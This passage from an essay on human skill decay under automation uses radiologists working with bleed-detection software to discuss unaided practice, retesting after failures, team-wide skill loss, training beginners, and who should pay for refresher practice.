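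Suppose the software is down for three days a year, during which the department reads 300 scans with 15 bleeds. If the practice raised the radiologists' detection rate during the outage from 50% to 75%, they would catch fewer than four more of the 15 bleeds. On these figures, the practice does far more harm than good. It could be worth the risk only if outages were much longer, or if the radiologists were nearly as good as the software.

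Having the radiologist record her own reading first avoids most of this harm. For urgent scans, the software should be able to interrupt her if it finds a probable bleed before she has opened the image. The patient then loses at most a few minutes, and the radiologist still has to search the image herself.

Aviation limits the risk in a similar way. A second pilot watches while the first flies by hand, at a time the captain considers suitable. The FAA also tells airlines to identify which manoeuvres pilots should practise only in a simulator. An airline can use a simulator to test how its pilots handle an engine failure, so it doesn't need to shut down an engine on a passenger flight.

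Some live practice may still be necessary, because no simulator reproduces everything. Hospitals already allow it when trainees treat patients under supervision. When experienced staff practice unaided, hospitals should similarly choose suitable cases, have a qualified colleague or the software check the work before a mistake can harm the patient, and tell patients that the hospital works this way. They should also spread these sessions fairly, because always scheduling them at the smallest clinic or on night shifts would expose the same patients to the risk each time.

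### After a failed test

A radiologist who fails a test should stop doing the work it covers until she has retrained. If she failed only the unaided test, she could still read scans with the software on.

The examiner then has to find out what went wrong, and can start with the pattern of errors. If she missed many bleeds but raised almost no false alarms, she may be too reluctant to flag a doubtful scan, and feedback on when to flag one may be enough. If she both missed bleeds and flagged clean scans, she is having trouble telling the two apart. Errors that cluster in one kind of bleed point to a gap in her knowledge. If she was accurate but ran out of time, she needs practice reading scans faster. The examiner should also ask about illness, exhaustion and unfamiliar equipment before concluding that she has lost any skill.

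Training should address that gap. Most of a general refresher course would cover what she can already do, whereas practicing on 50 scans with small bleeds near the skull, with immediate feedback on each, might correct the problem in a few sessions.

Supervised work comes next, because she may do well in a practice session and still struggle on a busy shift. The American rule for reactor operators who fall out of practice requires 40 hours under direction. A fixed period is easy to enforce, but a hospital could also require a minimum number of difficult cases, since 40 quiet hours would show little about her skill. During this period, a colleague should read each scan before seeing her report, because he may otherwise defer to it, just as she might defer to the software.

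She should then take a retest on new scans of the same difficulty. The retest should be longer than the original test, so that fewer people pass by luck. The hospital should repeat it about three months later, because people do best immediately after training.

Margondai and colleagues propose that a person should take back full responsibility only after showing that her capacity has returned. Until then, the developer, the employer and whoever authorised the arrangement would share it. Few legal systems divide responsibility this way, but a hospital could adopt the principle in its own disciplinary rules. Doing so would give radiologists less reason to hide a weakness.

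### When a whole team fails

If each of ten radiologists had an independent 10% chance of failing, five or more would fail the same test only about once in 600 tests. If that many do fail, the cause is almost certainly something they share, and the employer should investigate the workplace before sending anyone for retraining.

The test itself may be flawed, for instance because it used images from a scanner nobody had worked with. Otherwise, the most likely cause is that the job no longer gives people enough practice. Under Gan and Gan's rule, if each month radiologists lose 3% of their skill and their work adds back only 2% of the required level, they will all drift towards two-thirds of that level, however good they were to begin with. A retraining course would raise them above the required level only temporarily.

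The remedy in that case is to change the work by cutting the number of scans per shift, restoring unaided sessions or altering how the software presents its results. The FAA similarly advises airlines to use test results to check whether their own policies and procedures work. It warns that a policy requiring too much use of automation may erode pilots' manual skills, and it holds the airline and the pilot jointly responsible for proficiency.

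Employers may prefer to blame individuals because retraining ten people costs less than reducing everyone's workload. An outside body should therefore see the whole team's results and be able to require changes to the rota as well as further training.

### Beginners need teaching, not refreshers

A radiologist who never learned to search an unmarked scan will not learn it from ten minutes of practice a month. Beginners are also poor judges of what they need. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Experts can reasonably choose some of their own practice cases, but a teacher should choose most of a beginner's.

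Tsim and colleagues suggest deciding task by task how a learner should use AI. For some tasks, the AI can offer support while the learner does the reasoning. Others need a human expert, because the AI cannot supply the necessary judgement or because the learner would lose too much by handing the task over. The teacher gradually withdraws as the learner improves. If the learner starts following the AI's explanations passively, the teacher should take that task back from the AI and teach it in person. The scheme is a theory that still needs testing, but unlike rules that ban or permit AI for a whole year group, it allows for learners who may be at very different stages.

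A radiology trainee could read a large, varied set of scans with a teacher before she uses the software. Once she starts using it, she could record her own reading before she sees its marks. She needs many ordinary cases to learn what normal looks like. An experienced radiologist already knows that, so refreshers can concentrate on rare bleeds, surprise failures and the mistakes that the current version of the software makes.

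### Who pays

Twenty minutes of practice a week comes to about 15 hours a year, or roughly 1% of a full-time job. Teaching beginners takes much more time, because experts have to spend time on it too.

The employer should normally pay for practice, since it receives most of the savings from automation and decides how much unaided work remains. Practice should take place in paid hours, with a lighter workload to make room for it. If radiologists have to practise in the evenings, those with children or second jobs will do less, and their test scores will partly measure how much free time they have.

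Software vendors could bear part of the cost. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but that users now bear almost all of the burden. A vendor is well placed to build a practice mode that hides the software's marks, replays old cases and reproduces known failures. A large buyer could demand one in its contract. Small hospitals could share a library of cases and a simulator. There is a good case for public funding where the public needs the reserve of skill but no single employer profits from it, as with a regional emergency service.
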